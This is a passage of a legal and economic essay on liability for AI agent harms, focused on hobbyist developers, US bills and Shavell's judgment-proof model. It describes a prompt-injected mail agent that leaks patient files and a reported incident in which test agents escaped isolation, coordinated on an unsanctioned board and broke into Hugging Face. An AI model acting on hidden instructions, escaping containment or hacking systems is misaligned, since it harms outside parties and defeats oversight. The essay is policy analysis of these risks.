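The bill leaves unclear whether the clinic could sue. The relevant section's title refers to "harm to business or consumer", and the bill defines a claimant as any person, which includes companies. But the section that creates the right to sue gives it only to attorneys general, individuals, their representatives and classes of individuals. If courts apply that wording strictly, a clinic that is a company can't bring its own claim for $7 million in lost income, while a doctor who owns a practice personally could. The sponsors would probably want to settle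 this before any vote, since most of the money in a case like this one depends on it.

#### Open-source licences

Developers may not include terms that waive any right, or unreasonably limit liability, for harm their products cause. Such terms would be unenforceable, though that alone would change little for the patient, who never accepted the licence. Including them is itself a violation for which people can sue and the US attorney general can seek civil penalties.

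If an as-is disclaimer counts as a waiver or an unreasonable limit, most people who publish software covered by the bill's broad definition would break the law by attaching a standard licence. A court might decide that someone who charges nothing can reasonably accept no liability. The sponsors seem to have had in mind the terms that large companies impose on customers, and an exception for free licences would remove the problem without weakening protection for those customers.

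#### Later changes to the code

The bill protects a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's "substantial modification". A change qualifies only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. This is a problem for open-source developers, because an open-source licence authorises everyone to change the code.

Suppose the hobbyist had built in a confirmation step and the clinic's technician removed it. The hobbyist would say that the removal alone caused the loss. The clinic could answer that the licence allowed the change, so it wasn't a substantial modification. The hobbyist could still argue that the original agent wasn't defective when they distributed it, and that argument should be enough in a clear case. But the specific defence for modified products would help companies that forbid changes more than it would help people who invite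 them.

#### Making the deployer stand in

If a developer is insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the bill lets the claimant recover from the deployer as if the deployer were the developer. The clinic would then owe the patient whatever the hobbyist would have owed, including under strict liability, even if the clinic had been careful. It could try to recover the money from the hobbyist, but on a $3 million judgment it would get at most $50,000.

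A deployer can leave the case only if the developer is in court and can pay "any likely judgment". An organisation that installs a wealthy company's tool can therefore usually expect to drop out of the suit, unless it modified or misused the tool, but one that installs the hobbyist's agent can't. This solves much of the patient's problem and gives the clinic a reason to check free software before connecting it to medical records. It would also make hobbyists' tools less attractive to any organisation careful about liability, however well built they are.

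Small developers could reduce this risk by stating what their tools are for. A deployer who intentionally uses a product contrary to its intended use takes on a developer's liability. If the developer hasn't specified an intended use, courts infer one from the market and the way the tool reaches people. A line on the project's page restricting the agent to personal mail would help the hobbyist shift blame to a clinic that read the restriction and ignored it. The hobbyist could still be liable, because strict liability also covers misuse that the developer should have foreseen.

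#### Old code and foreign developers

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm or the conduct that caused it came earlier. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. A person who published an agent in 2024 and then forgot about it could face strict liability in 2027. The threat of liability can't make people more careful about something they have already done, so applying the bill to past conduct would help victims but do little for safety, except where the developer can still fix or withdraw the tool.

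Before making a product available to Americans, foreign developers would have to appoint a permanent US resident as their agent to receive legal papers. The attorney general would keep a public register of these agents. A programmer in Lisbon who uploads a free tool to GitHub makes it available to Americans. Few hobbyists would hire an agent to release a free tool, and many would probably never learn of the requirement.

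#### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors present liability as a light form of regulation. A one-page summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's site stresses that the bill doesn't prescribe specific steps for developers. This freedom is valuable to a company with engineers and lawyers, but a lone developer might prefer a short list of required precautions, because following it would be easier than guessing what a jury will think reasonable several years later.

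*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued against the bill, saying that it and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. That claim about the whole industry is harder to support than the narrower objection that the bill imposes the same duties on a hobbyist as on OpenAI, even though its sponsors have given no reason for wanting to reach hobbyists.

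### Blackburn's draft and the RISE Act

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act, which runs to nearly 300 pages. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft as imposing a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm and allowing claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. These provisions closely resemble those of the AI LEAD Act, including the rule that deployers who substantially modify or intentionally misuse a product count as developers.

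That rule would help the hobbyist if a clinic rewrote the agent and the new version leaked files. But small developers who train an open-weight model further and offer the result to others would take on a developer's liability for a system that mostly came from someone else. A fairer rule would make modifiers liable for what they changed and keep the original developer liable for existing faults.

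The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law, so hosts such as GitHub would lose their best defence against claims over the code they carry. This would bring the law closer to what Choi wants, but hosts might respond by refusing AI tools from people they can't identify. Barnes & Thornburg warn that the draft may leave many state laws in force despite its stated aim of a single national rulebook, so small developers might still have to follow state rules.

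Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, instead proposed reducing developers' liability. Her RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing the system, its instructions, its limits and the ways it is known to fail. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing.

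The reasoning is that professionals who know enough about a tool can judge when to trust it. This fits a radiologist who checks an AI system's reading of a scan, but it fits the mail agent badly. An employee tidying a mailbox isn't exercising medical judgement, so the hobbyist would probably get no protection. The hobbyist might also struggle to meet the conditions, since only the upstream company knows how it trained and tested the model. Other proposals would protect developers certified by an approved private body.

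### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, the site where many small developers get their models. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack.

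The break-in changed what legislators wanted liability law to do. The AI LEAD Act's sponsors had been thinking mainly of people harmed by chatbots they were using. Hugging Face had no part in the test that went wrong, so it was an outsider, like the patient in the mail-agent example. Also, no person had ordered the attack, and hacking laws usually depend on what a human intended.

Some of the bills that followed had little to do with compensation. On the day of OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act, which he had published as a draft in June. Its full title refers to access, gatekeepers and non-discriminatory transfer, so it mostly concerns how agents may connect to other companies' services. A bipartisan House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve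 their technical records, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Those records could help a later claimant show what went wrong.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House chose lawsuits over new rules. On 29 September President Trump met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Eastland (2026) expects in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the approach will lead to conflicts over who pays. Relying on lawsuits is reasonable when the defendant is OpenAI, but much less promising when the defendant cannot pay a judgment.

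#### Gaps in existing law

Stanciuc also reports experts' doubts that American law covers agents that go rogue. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, discussed the question with senators on 30 September, at a hearing that Hawley chaired. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm thought state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil claims, because judges have long adapted old principles to new technology. He saw a bigger problem in criminal law, where prosecutors may have to prove an intention that no human had.

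Ohm nevertheless wanted Congress to go further. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths linked to AI-related cyber incidents.

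The injured patient might well qualify under Ohm's second proposal, since an outsider used the mail agent to steal files. The clinic would not, because its loss is financial. Limiting strict liability to physical injury would keep the hobbyist's liability well below the full $10 million, but the hobbyist would still be strictly liable for the injury even after adding every sensible safeguard.

Most of the Republicans on the panel were more worried about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged the fears about AI but prioritized continued innovation. Their argument concerns frontier AI companies and has little bearing on a small tool that tidies email.

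#### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, before Congress acted, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

Like the claim against the hobbyist, the case depends partly on what the developer should have foreseen and which precautions were missing. A ruling for California could make it harder for any developer to argue that an agent's behaviour was unforeseeable. But OpenAI was testing powerful agents in its own facilities, with its own staff and monitoring, so a judge could hold it to a high standard without implying that an amateur who published a mail tool should have anticipated the same things. A state can also pursue goals other than compensation,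 such as changing how a company tests its models, and those goals remain worthwhile even when the defendant can't pay.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by agents

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Reports conflict on whether they had already introduced it. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described it as introduced, while LaCasse wrote that they planned to introduce it. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced".

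The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law used to convict Robert Morris for his worm. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the fullest account of its terms. Operators, the people who run an agent, would face civil and criminal liability if they were reckless about the hacking damage it does. Developers would face the same liability if they knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking and failed to build in reasonable safeguards against it. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

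Before the bill came out, Hawley told reporters that it would punish "reckless design". Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, whereas "should have known" describes ordinary negligence. If 葉's account is accurate, a developer could commit a federal crime through carelessness alone, whereas Morris knew that he was entering other people's computers.

Murphy argued that executives should face prison if their products do this kind of damage. Unlike damages, a criminal penalty can deter someone with no money. It would also be harder on a hobbyist than on a company that can pay a fine and hire a defence team.

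The bill probably wouldn't apply to the mail agent's author, because the clinic's employee gave the agent access to the mailbox and the agent didn't break into anything. The unknown sender obtained files without permission, which hacking law already covers.

The Australian fitness-class case is a closer fit. If the agent did break into the booking software, a court would ask whether the user was reckless in deploying it and whether its developer took reasonable precautions. A small developer could hardly claim not to know that an agent built on a leading model could hack into other systems, since the break-in at Hugging Face was front-page news. The developer's defence would depend on safeguards, such as preventing the agent from running arbitrary code or contacting sites the user hadn't approved.

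The hearing also touched on whether to restrict open-weight models, which people can run without supervision and modify to remove safety limits. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had urged policymakers not to ban them. A ban would affect many small developers more than any liability rule would, because it would take away the models they build on.

### Trahan's CLAIM Act draft

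Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm caused by the developers' agents. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

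The CLAIM Act draft is meant to help people like the patient, who neither installed the agent nor agreed to anything. American negligence law already lets such people sue, so the draft would matter mainly if it eased the burden of proof or settled that developers owe outsiders a duty of care.

The patient already has a fairly good negligence case against the hobbyist, and making it easier to win wouldn't add to the $50,000 available. Lowering the burden of proof would matter more in the claim against the model's maker, which is harder to prove. The patient could have a realistic claim against someone able to pay if the final bill treats that company as a developer of the agent. If "developer" means only the person who assembled the agent, the bill would mostly help patients win judgments they can't collect.

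The clinic chose to install the agent, so it would have difficulty claiming to be a third party. It would probably have to bear the lost income itself, unless it could persuade a court that the model's maker, with which it had no dealings, had harmed it.

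## Economic models of developers who cannot pay

A victim who wins a judgment against a penniless developer goes uncompensated, and the prospect of that judgment may have done little to make the developer careful. Economists still study this problem with the model from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In the model, people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause have too little reason to take precautions or to stay out of a risky activity altogether.

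### The model on the mail-agent figures

In Shavell's model, a person chooses a level of care, x, which costs effort and lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident causes a loss of fixed size, L. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L

Someone who had to pay for every loss would choose the spending on care, x, that minimises x + p(x) × L, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and L is the loss it causes. But a person whose assets, A, are smaller than L can lose only A, so they minimise x + p(x) × A and take less care. For example, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 as if it cost $30,000.

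The mail agent's developer decides only whether to do the $4,000 of work on the confirmation step. Shavell's model fits this decision well because he treats care as effort, not as money taken out of savings.

| Rule | Expected cost to the hobbyist without the step | Expected cost with the step | Assets at which the step pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 1% of A | $4,000 + 0.2% of A | $500,000 |
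| Negligence | 1% of A | $4,000 | $400,000 |

Adding the step saves a hobbyist 0.8% of A under strict liability, because they still pay for the accidents it fails to prevent. Under negligence, it saves them the full 1% because a hobbyist who adds it owes nothing.

A hobbyist with $50,000 who thought only about money would skip the step under either rule. Taking it would save the hobbyist only $400 under strict liability and $500 under negligence, even though it would spare other people an expected loss of $80,000.

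The two thresholds are close because the step prevents most of the losses. If it lowered the risk only to 0.6%, the hobbyist would need $1 million for the step to be worth taking under strict liability, but still only $400,000 under negligence. The negligence threshold is lower only if courts charge a careless hobbyist for every loss, including the one in five that the step would not have prevented in the original example. If experts could identify those losses and courts excluded them, carelessness would cost 0.8% of A and the negligence threshold would rise to $500,000, the same as under strict liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, studied more realistic versions of the model and found that negligence may even produce less care than strict liability.

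The calculation assumes that the hobbyist is rational, that victims always sue, that courts judge care accurately, and that nobody worries about reputation or conscience. Real hobbyists probably do worry. Under negligence, conscience and pride together would have to be worth $3,500 to the hobbyist to make up the difference, which is plausible for someone who doesn't want to hurt strangers. Fear could also make up the difference, but only if losing all their savings felt as bad as losing $400,000. Many hobbyists have probably never thought about liability at all, so no rule affects what they do.

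The cost of adding the step matters as much as the liability rule. If an AI coding assistant cut that cost from $4,000 to $400, the thresholds would fall to $50,000 under strict liability and $40,000 under negligence, and this hobbyist would have a financial reason to add the step. Cheap, ready-made safeguards may therefore do more to make tools like this one safer than any change in the law.

### Large companies near insolvency

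Even a very large company can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would destroy $1 trillion of property in one case and $5 trillion in the other, and the more dangerous release is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so liability gives it no reason to give up the larger profit. Under negligence, choosing the safer release makes the company more likely to persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, and so more likely to survive a disaster. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers can use this argument to urge its leaders to choose the safer release, but have no such argument under strict liability.

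Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how large this advantage can be. A developer that has $5 billion and could cause $200 billion of harm can choose among three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

Under strict liability, the basic programme is the cheapest for the company, at $10 million plus 1% of its $5 billion, or $60 million. Under negligence, the advanced programme is cheaper if courts accept it as reasonable care, because the company avoids liability by spending $50 million. The comprehensive programme is best for society, but if courts require it, the company does better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to encourage both of the costlier programmes, but on these figures the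 incentive is too weak for the comprehensive one.

### Activity levels

Strict liability can also influence how much of a risky activity people do, an advantage these calculations leave out. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the shop because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but hardly any court would call a careful driver negligent for choosing them. A driver who had to pay for every accident would take the scenic route only if the view was worth the added risk.

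Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that strict liability also encourages precautions that courts can't easily examine. A court can check whether a blasting company put up a barrier, but it will struggle to judge how well the company trained its workers. Under strict liability, the court needs to know only how much harm the blast did, and the company has reason to weigh every precaution. In the mail-agent example, the code shows whether the confirmation step is there, but not how many hostile emails the hobbyist tried on the agent before releasing it.

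For these reasons, Shavell thinks American courts are wrong to reserve strict liability for uncommon activities. He found no similar restriction in the civil codes of a wide range of countries, including France, Brazil, China and Russia. In the leading French case, from 1930, a department store had to pay after its delivery truck hit a girl, although nobody could show that the driver had been careless. If American courts took Shavell's view, developers wouldn't escape strict liability for AI tools just because releasing them had become common.

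The disagreement described earlier is also about activity levels. Weil argues that negligence law doesn't cover the decision to release advanced AI when no further precaution is possible. Ramakrishnan replies that such a release can equally be called too much activity or too little care, and that courts already judge such choices. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger on legal doctrine, though juries may still find it easier to condemn a missing safeguard than a whole product.

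The dispute hardly affects the hobbyist. Even with the confirmation step, the agent imposes an expected loss of $20,000 on other people. Strict liability is supposed to make the hobbyist weigh that loss before publishing, but a hobbyist with $50,000 in assets expects to pay only $100, or 0.2% of those assets. The activity-level argument holds only for defendants who can pay for most of the harm.

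### Benefits that go to other people

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) writes that AI developers and their customers largely capture the benefits of more capable systems, while third parties bear most of the risk. This may be true of companies that sell access to their models, but a hobbyist who gives a tool away captures almost none of the benefit.

On the earlier figures, a hobbyist rich enough to pay for all the harm would lose $24,000 by releasing an agent with the confirmation step, although society would gain $76,000. If everyone in that position keeps their work private, there will be too few free tools. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably reduced the supply of some vaccines in a similar way.

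Shavell's answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes and Weil shares, is the "combined use of strict liability and subsidies". Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could run such a scheme and objects that a general subsidy wouldn't change particular decisions. A company that is strictly liable whenever someone misuses code written by its model will want the model to refuse requests for code that could be misused, however large its grant. Only a payment for that specific capability would change the company's decision.

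Paying the hobbyist to add the safeguard makes more sense than paying them to release the tool. A general grant for useful free software would pay the same with or without the confirmation step, while $4,000 for the step itself would prevent an expected loss of $80,000. However, the right projects are hard to find among millions, and some developers might leave safeguards out in order to be paid to add them.

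A judgment-proof developer already receives a kind of subsidy from the people they might injure. The hobbyist can release the agent without the step at an expected cost of $500, while the patient and the clinic bear the rest of an expected $100,000 loss. Developers who understand this may release too many unsafe tools, while those who fear lawsuits more than they need to may release too few good ones. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier stresses the second danger and fears that differing state liability rules will put smaller developers at a disadvantage. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) disputes his argument.

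### Reasons not to test or keep records

Liability can discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their software is. Test results can help show that a company was diligent, but Ramakrishnan points out that they can also show it knew of a serious risk, in which case it may have to pay punitive damages, extra sums meant to punish it. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same reason not to test them thoroughly. Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, because punitive damages would remain and proof that a product causes harm is even more damaging when the claimant doesn't need to prove fault.

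Suppose the hobbyist sends the agent ten emails with hidden instructions and it follows two of them. Publishing that result would warn the clinic, but it would also prove that the hobbyist knew of the danger, which could decide the case under a gross negligence standard. A hobbyist who never runs the test avoids creating that evidence. This incentive not to test is weaker for a hobbyist than for a company, because punitive damages add nothing once someone has lost everything. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that the leading AI companies investigate their models' risks, but that supervision would be hard to extend to weekend projects.

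Liability also gives developers a reason to release their tools in ways that leave no record of use. A company that runs its own model can log its use, but if an attacker uses a downloaded model, the victims may never learn which one. In Shavell's model, if victims have only an even chance of tracing the harm to its developer, the developer's expected cost of an accident halves. The hobbyist would then need $1 million in assets before the confirmation step was worth adding under strict liability, or $800,000 under negligence.

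The mail agent would be easy to trace because the clinic knows what it installed. But a hobbyist who hosted the agent would hold a record of every message it forwarded, unlike one who only published the code. Hosting is safer in one important way, since the author can fix a fault for all users at once. Fear of liability therefore gives hobbyists a reason to publish only the code, which makes faults harder to fix.

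### Making other parties pay

If liability can't make the hobbyist careful, it may still influence a richer party that has some control over the tool. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains that the richer party will insist on precautions if it can observe how careful the developer is. Otherwise, its liability may still discourage risky projects, but it won't directly improve the care taken in them.

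#### Joint and several liability

Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who must try to recover the others' shares. Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the fault for the patient's $3 million loss to the hobbyist, 30% to the clinic and 20% to the upstream developer. The patient can collect the full $3 million from the upstream developer. That company can then recover $900,000 from the clinic but only $50,000 from the hobbyist. Unless the law makes the clinic share the shortfall, the upstream developer ends up paying $2.05 million, though it was assigned only 20% of the fault.

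This benefits the patient and gives the company a reason to care about what people build on its model. The main objection is that the company pays for carelessness it may have been unable to prevent. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed, Part II* calls it unreasonable to make a company such as Anthropic bear the liability risk for everything its customers do, if its models are fundamental to almost every industry. An upstream company could also protect itself by refusing to serve small developers. If the jury found the company entirely blameless, the patient could not collect from it under joint and several liability.

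#### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

Guido Calabresi, the judge in the drug-overdose case described earlier, argued as a law professor that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That appears to be the hobbyist, who could have added the confirmation step for $4,000. But an upstream developer can spread the cost over many tools. If it spent $1 million adding the step to a software kit from which 1,000 people build agents, the cost would be $1,000 per tool. The clinic might have prevented the whole loss by stopping employees from connecting new software to accounts that hold patient files, although every other clinic would have to do the same.

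The main objection is that courts would have to compare costs that nobody has measured. The cheapest avoider may also differ for each part of the harm, since a backup would have saved the deleted files but wouldn't have stopped the leak. And if a court decided the hobbyist was the cheapest avoider, the rule would achieve very little, because the hobbyist has only $50,000 to lose.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider a similar choice for regulators. They count people who build software around someone else's model as downstream developers, which includes the hobbyist. Such developers may lack the information about the underlying model that they need to manage its risks, and there are too many of them for one set of rules to suit everyone. Upstream developers have more resources but can't predict every modification. Williams and colleagues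 expect that regulators will need to make upstream developers reduce the risks of later modifications. They would place duties on downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They also warn that upstream companies might become too restrictive.

A company that sells access to its model is fairly well placed to supervise a mail tool, because the model's instructions to forward and delete messages pass through the company's servers. Its terms could require tools to include a confirmation step, and it could look for tools that lack one. A company that has published its model's weights does not see how people use them.

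Some proposals would make upstream developers pay only for the worst harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes model legislation to hold leading AI companies strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those caused by an AI model that helps develop a bioweapon, because no victim, deployer or insurer could absorb the loss. The clinic's $10 million is far below that scale.

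#### Hosts and deployers

The host can see the mail agent's code but not the mailboxes it works on. Checking one project for a confirmation step would cost little, but GitHub receives 17.9 billion uploads a year, so checking every upload would cost $179 million a year even at one cent each. Checking only popular projects designed to access email would make more sense. The main objection to host liability is that a site earns little from a free project, and removing a doubtful one would usually be cheaper than investigating it.

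The case for making the clinic pay is stronger than the case for making the host pay, because the clinic knew what was in the mailbox and benefited from the agent. Like the AI LEAD Act's rule on deployers, this would encourage checks but also discourage clinics from using free tools. The main objection is that few clinics can judge an agent's code, and a small practice might not be able to pay $3 million either.

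### Compulsory insurance

The hobbyist has almost no financial reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because 99.5% of the premium for a policy covering the full $10 million would go toward losses the hobbyist could never have paid. The law could require insurance, as most American states do for drivers. If insurers charged only the expected cost of claims, full cover under strict liability would cost $100,000 without the confirmation step and $20,000 with it. The $80,000 saving would give the hobbyist a strong reason to add the step, which takes $4,000 of work.

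But the hobbyist couldn't afford the first premium and probably wouldn't pay the second just to give software away. Shavell (2005) shows that requiring people to insure against the full possible loss can shut out those whose activity does more good than harm, because they can't pay for cover in advance. The best requirement may therefore be well below that loss.

A much smaller policy would be enough to get the hobbyist to add the step. Suppose the law required the hobbyist's insurance and savings together to reach $600,000. The step would then save the hobbyist 0.8% of that sum, or $4,800, which is more than it costs. The premium for an agent with the step would be about $1,100. The requirement would not work as compensation, though, because the patient and the clinic could collect at most $600,000 of their $10 million loss.

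How insurance affects developers' care depends on whether insurers can observe it. An insurer can read public code and check whether it includes a given precaution, which gives open-source tools an advantage over closed ones, but it can't see how carefully the author reviewed the rest. Where insurers can't observe care at all, Shavell found that compulsory full cover removes the incentive to take any. Even partial cover can weaken that incentive, because paying the premium leaves people with less to lose. A person with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium has $170,000 left at risk.

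The law could also bar people with too few assets from releasing agents. A $500,000 minimum would remove the mail agent and most other hobby projects from the internet, however safe they were.

Existing proposals for AI insurance focus on larger developers. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* discusses requiring insurance for anyone who trains or deploys advanced AI. In a talk announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he suggested that the required amount should rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Under that rule, the developer of a mail-tidying tool would probably need little or no cover of their own, while the company behind the tool's model might need a great deal, which insurers might not be willing to sell.

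Victims can also insure themselves. The clinic could buy a policy against lost data and income, and its insurer would have reason to ask which agents its employees use. Insurance may cover the losses more efficiently than a lawsuit. Shavell cites a survey finding that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid through the American tort system, with lawyers and others taking the rest. A patient is less likely to be insured against everything that follows from a missed treatment. A public fund could cover those losses, as some states' funds do for people hit by uninsured drivers, but taxpayers or other developers would have to finance it, and it would give the hobbyist no reason to add the step.

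### Safe harbours for certified developers

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes one for companies that build the most advanced models. Private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would certify companies that volunteered to meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect these companies from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to attract companies.

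The clinic could benefit from this, because Ball suggests, among other measures, making models more resistant to prompt injection. If certification led the upstream developer to train its model to resist these attacks, every mail tool built on that model would become safer. But if the agent still followed the hidden instructions, a certified company might argue that this was misuse and that the patient couldn't sue. The patient could answer that the sender wasn't anybody's customer. The main objection to the scheme is that if the company won, the patient would lose the defendant most able to pay.

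Ball doesn't propose certifying hobbyists, and few would probably apply. Protection from all liability would be worth at most $500 to the mail agent's author, while a certifier would presumably require the step that costs $4,000, and might charge a fee as well. Developers of open-weight models might struggle to qualify because, as Ball notes, they often can't monitor how people use their models, and others can remove the safeguards.

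## Measured effects of liability on innovation and safety

The economic models predict that liability may make developers more careful, drive them out of the market, or barely affect those with little to lose. Economists have tested such predictions mainly in other industries, where patents, accident reports and surveys go back decades. Liability was associated with more research among manufacturers but less invention in medical implants. Much of this apparent conflict disappears when the studies are grouped by who faced the liability and what they stood to gain from the risky activity.

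### Research spending and new products

Liability can lead a company to do more research, because safer designs attract fewer claims, or to do less, because new products bring new risks. In 1993 the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s to see which effect was stronger. Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that Viscusi and Moore found a strong positive correlation between what firms spent on liability insurance and their research intensity, which is how much research they did relative to their size. For the average firm, liability costs raised research intensity by 15%, but at very high costs the effect became negative.

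Viscusi and Moore compared different firms, not the same firms before and after a change in the law. Inventive firms may sell riskier products and pay more for insurance, which would produce some of the same pattern. The firms they studied also had sales, insurers and research budgets, and the mail agent's author has none of these. The reversal at high liability costs is more relevant here than the 15% figure, because a $10 million claim against someone with $50,000 is extreme by any manufacturer's standard. Nobody knows at what cost the effect would reverse for an individual.

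Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied what happened to inventors when the law reduced their customers' liability. Some American states cap the compensation juries can award for losses such as pain and suffering, which reduces what doctors can lose in malpractice suits. Galasso and Luo used inventors' addresses to link patents to states, with data from 1985 to 2005, according to a Cato Institute research brief. In states with caps, inventors obtained roughly 14% fewer patents on medical instruments, according to an earlier draft of the paper.

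The proposed explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that prevent injuries, so capping damages weakens demand for those devices. The effect was strongest in the fields of medicine where malpractice claims were most likely, which supports this explanation. But device makers sell across the country, so a cap in an inventor's home state changes the liability of only some of their customers.

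The clinic in the mail-agent example is in the same position as the doctors. If clinics expected to pay for leaked files, they would look for agents that ask before forwarding anything. A company selling such an agent would gain customers, but the hobbyist, who gives the tool away, would gain only users and perhaps some reputation. Liability for deployers may therefore encourage safer commercial tools but do little to make free ones safer.

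A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026), matched lawsuits with new products from leading medical-device firms. After being sued, firms introduced fewer new products, as did other firms selling the same type of device. The study found no effect on other types of device and no slowdown in patenting. So firms kept inventing but became more reluctant to launch products. A hobbyist could react the same way, by continuing to write tools but keeping them private.

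### Suppliers who left the implant market

The clearest evidence that liability can reduce innovation comes from companies that supplied materials for other manufacturers' products. In the late 1980s serious problems emerged with artificial jaw joints, and the leading manufacturer, Vitek, filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Many patients with Vitek joints then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. A leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued its silicone suppliers.

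Large suppliers had routinely warned device makers that the suppliers took no responsibility for testing implants. They were sued anyway, and a growing number stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants.

Galasso and Luo used patent text to identify implants among American medical-device patents filed between 1985 and 1995. They compared implants with other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those products' failures could themselves have discouraged inventors. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell among American firms relative to foreign ones, which had better access to foreign suppliers. A general loss of interest in implants would probably have affected both groups.

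Galasso and Luo (2022) confirmed in the published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, that the suppliers' own patenting in polymers did not fall noticeably. Implants were a small part of these companies' business, so they lost little by leaving. In 1998 Congress exempted from liability suppliers that took no part in designing or making implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present the recovery only as an illustration. They estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not subtract the cost of injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

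The hobbyist, like Vitek, is too poor to pay a large judgment, and the upstream developer resembles DuPont. Galasso and Luo expect suppliers of general-purpose inputs to pull back when harm is hard to predict and many of their customers are small enough to go bankrupt. They name AI and robotics, where start-ups matter a great deal, as natural examples. Their study is good evidence for the worry that AI companies would stop serving small developers if they had to pay for those developers' mistakes.

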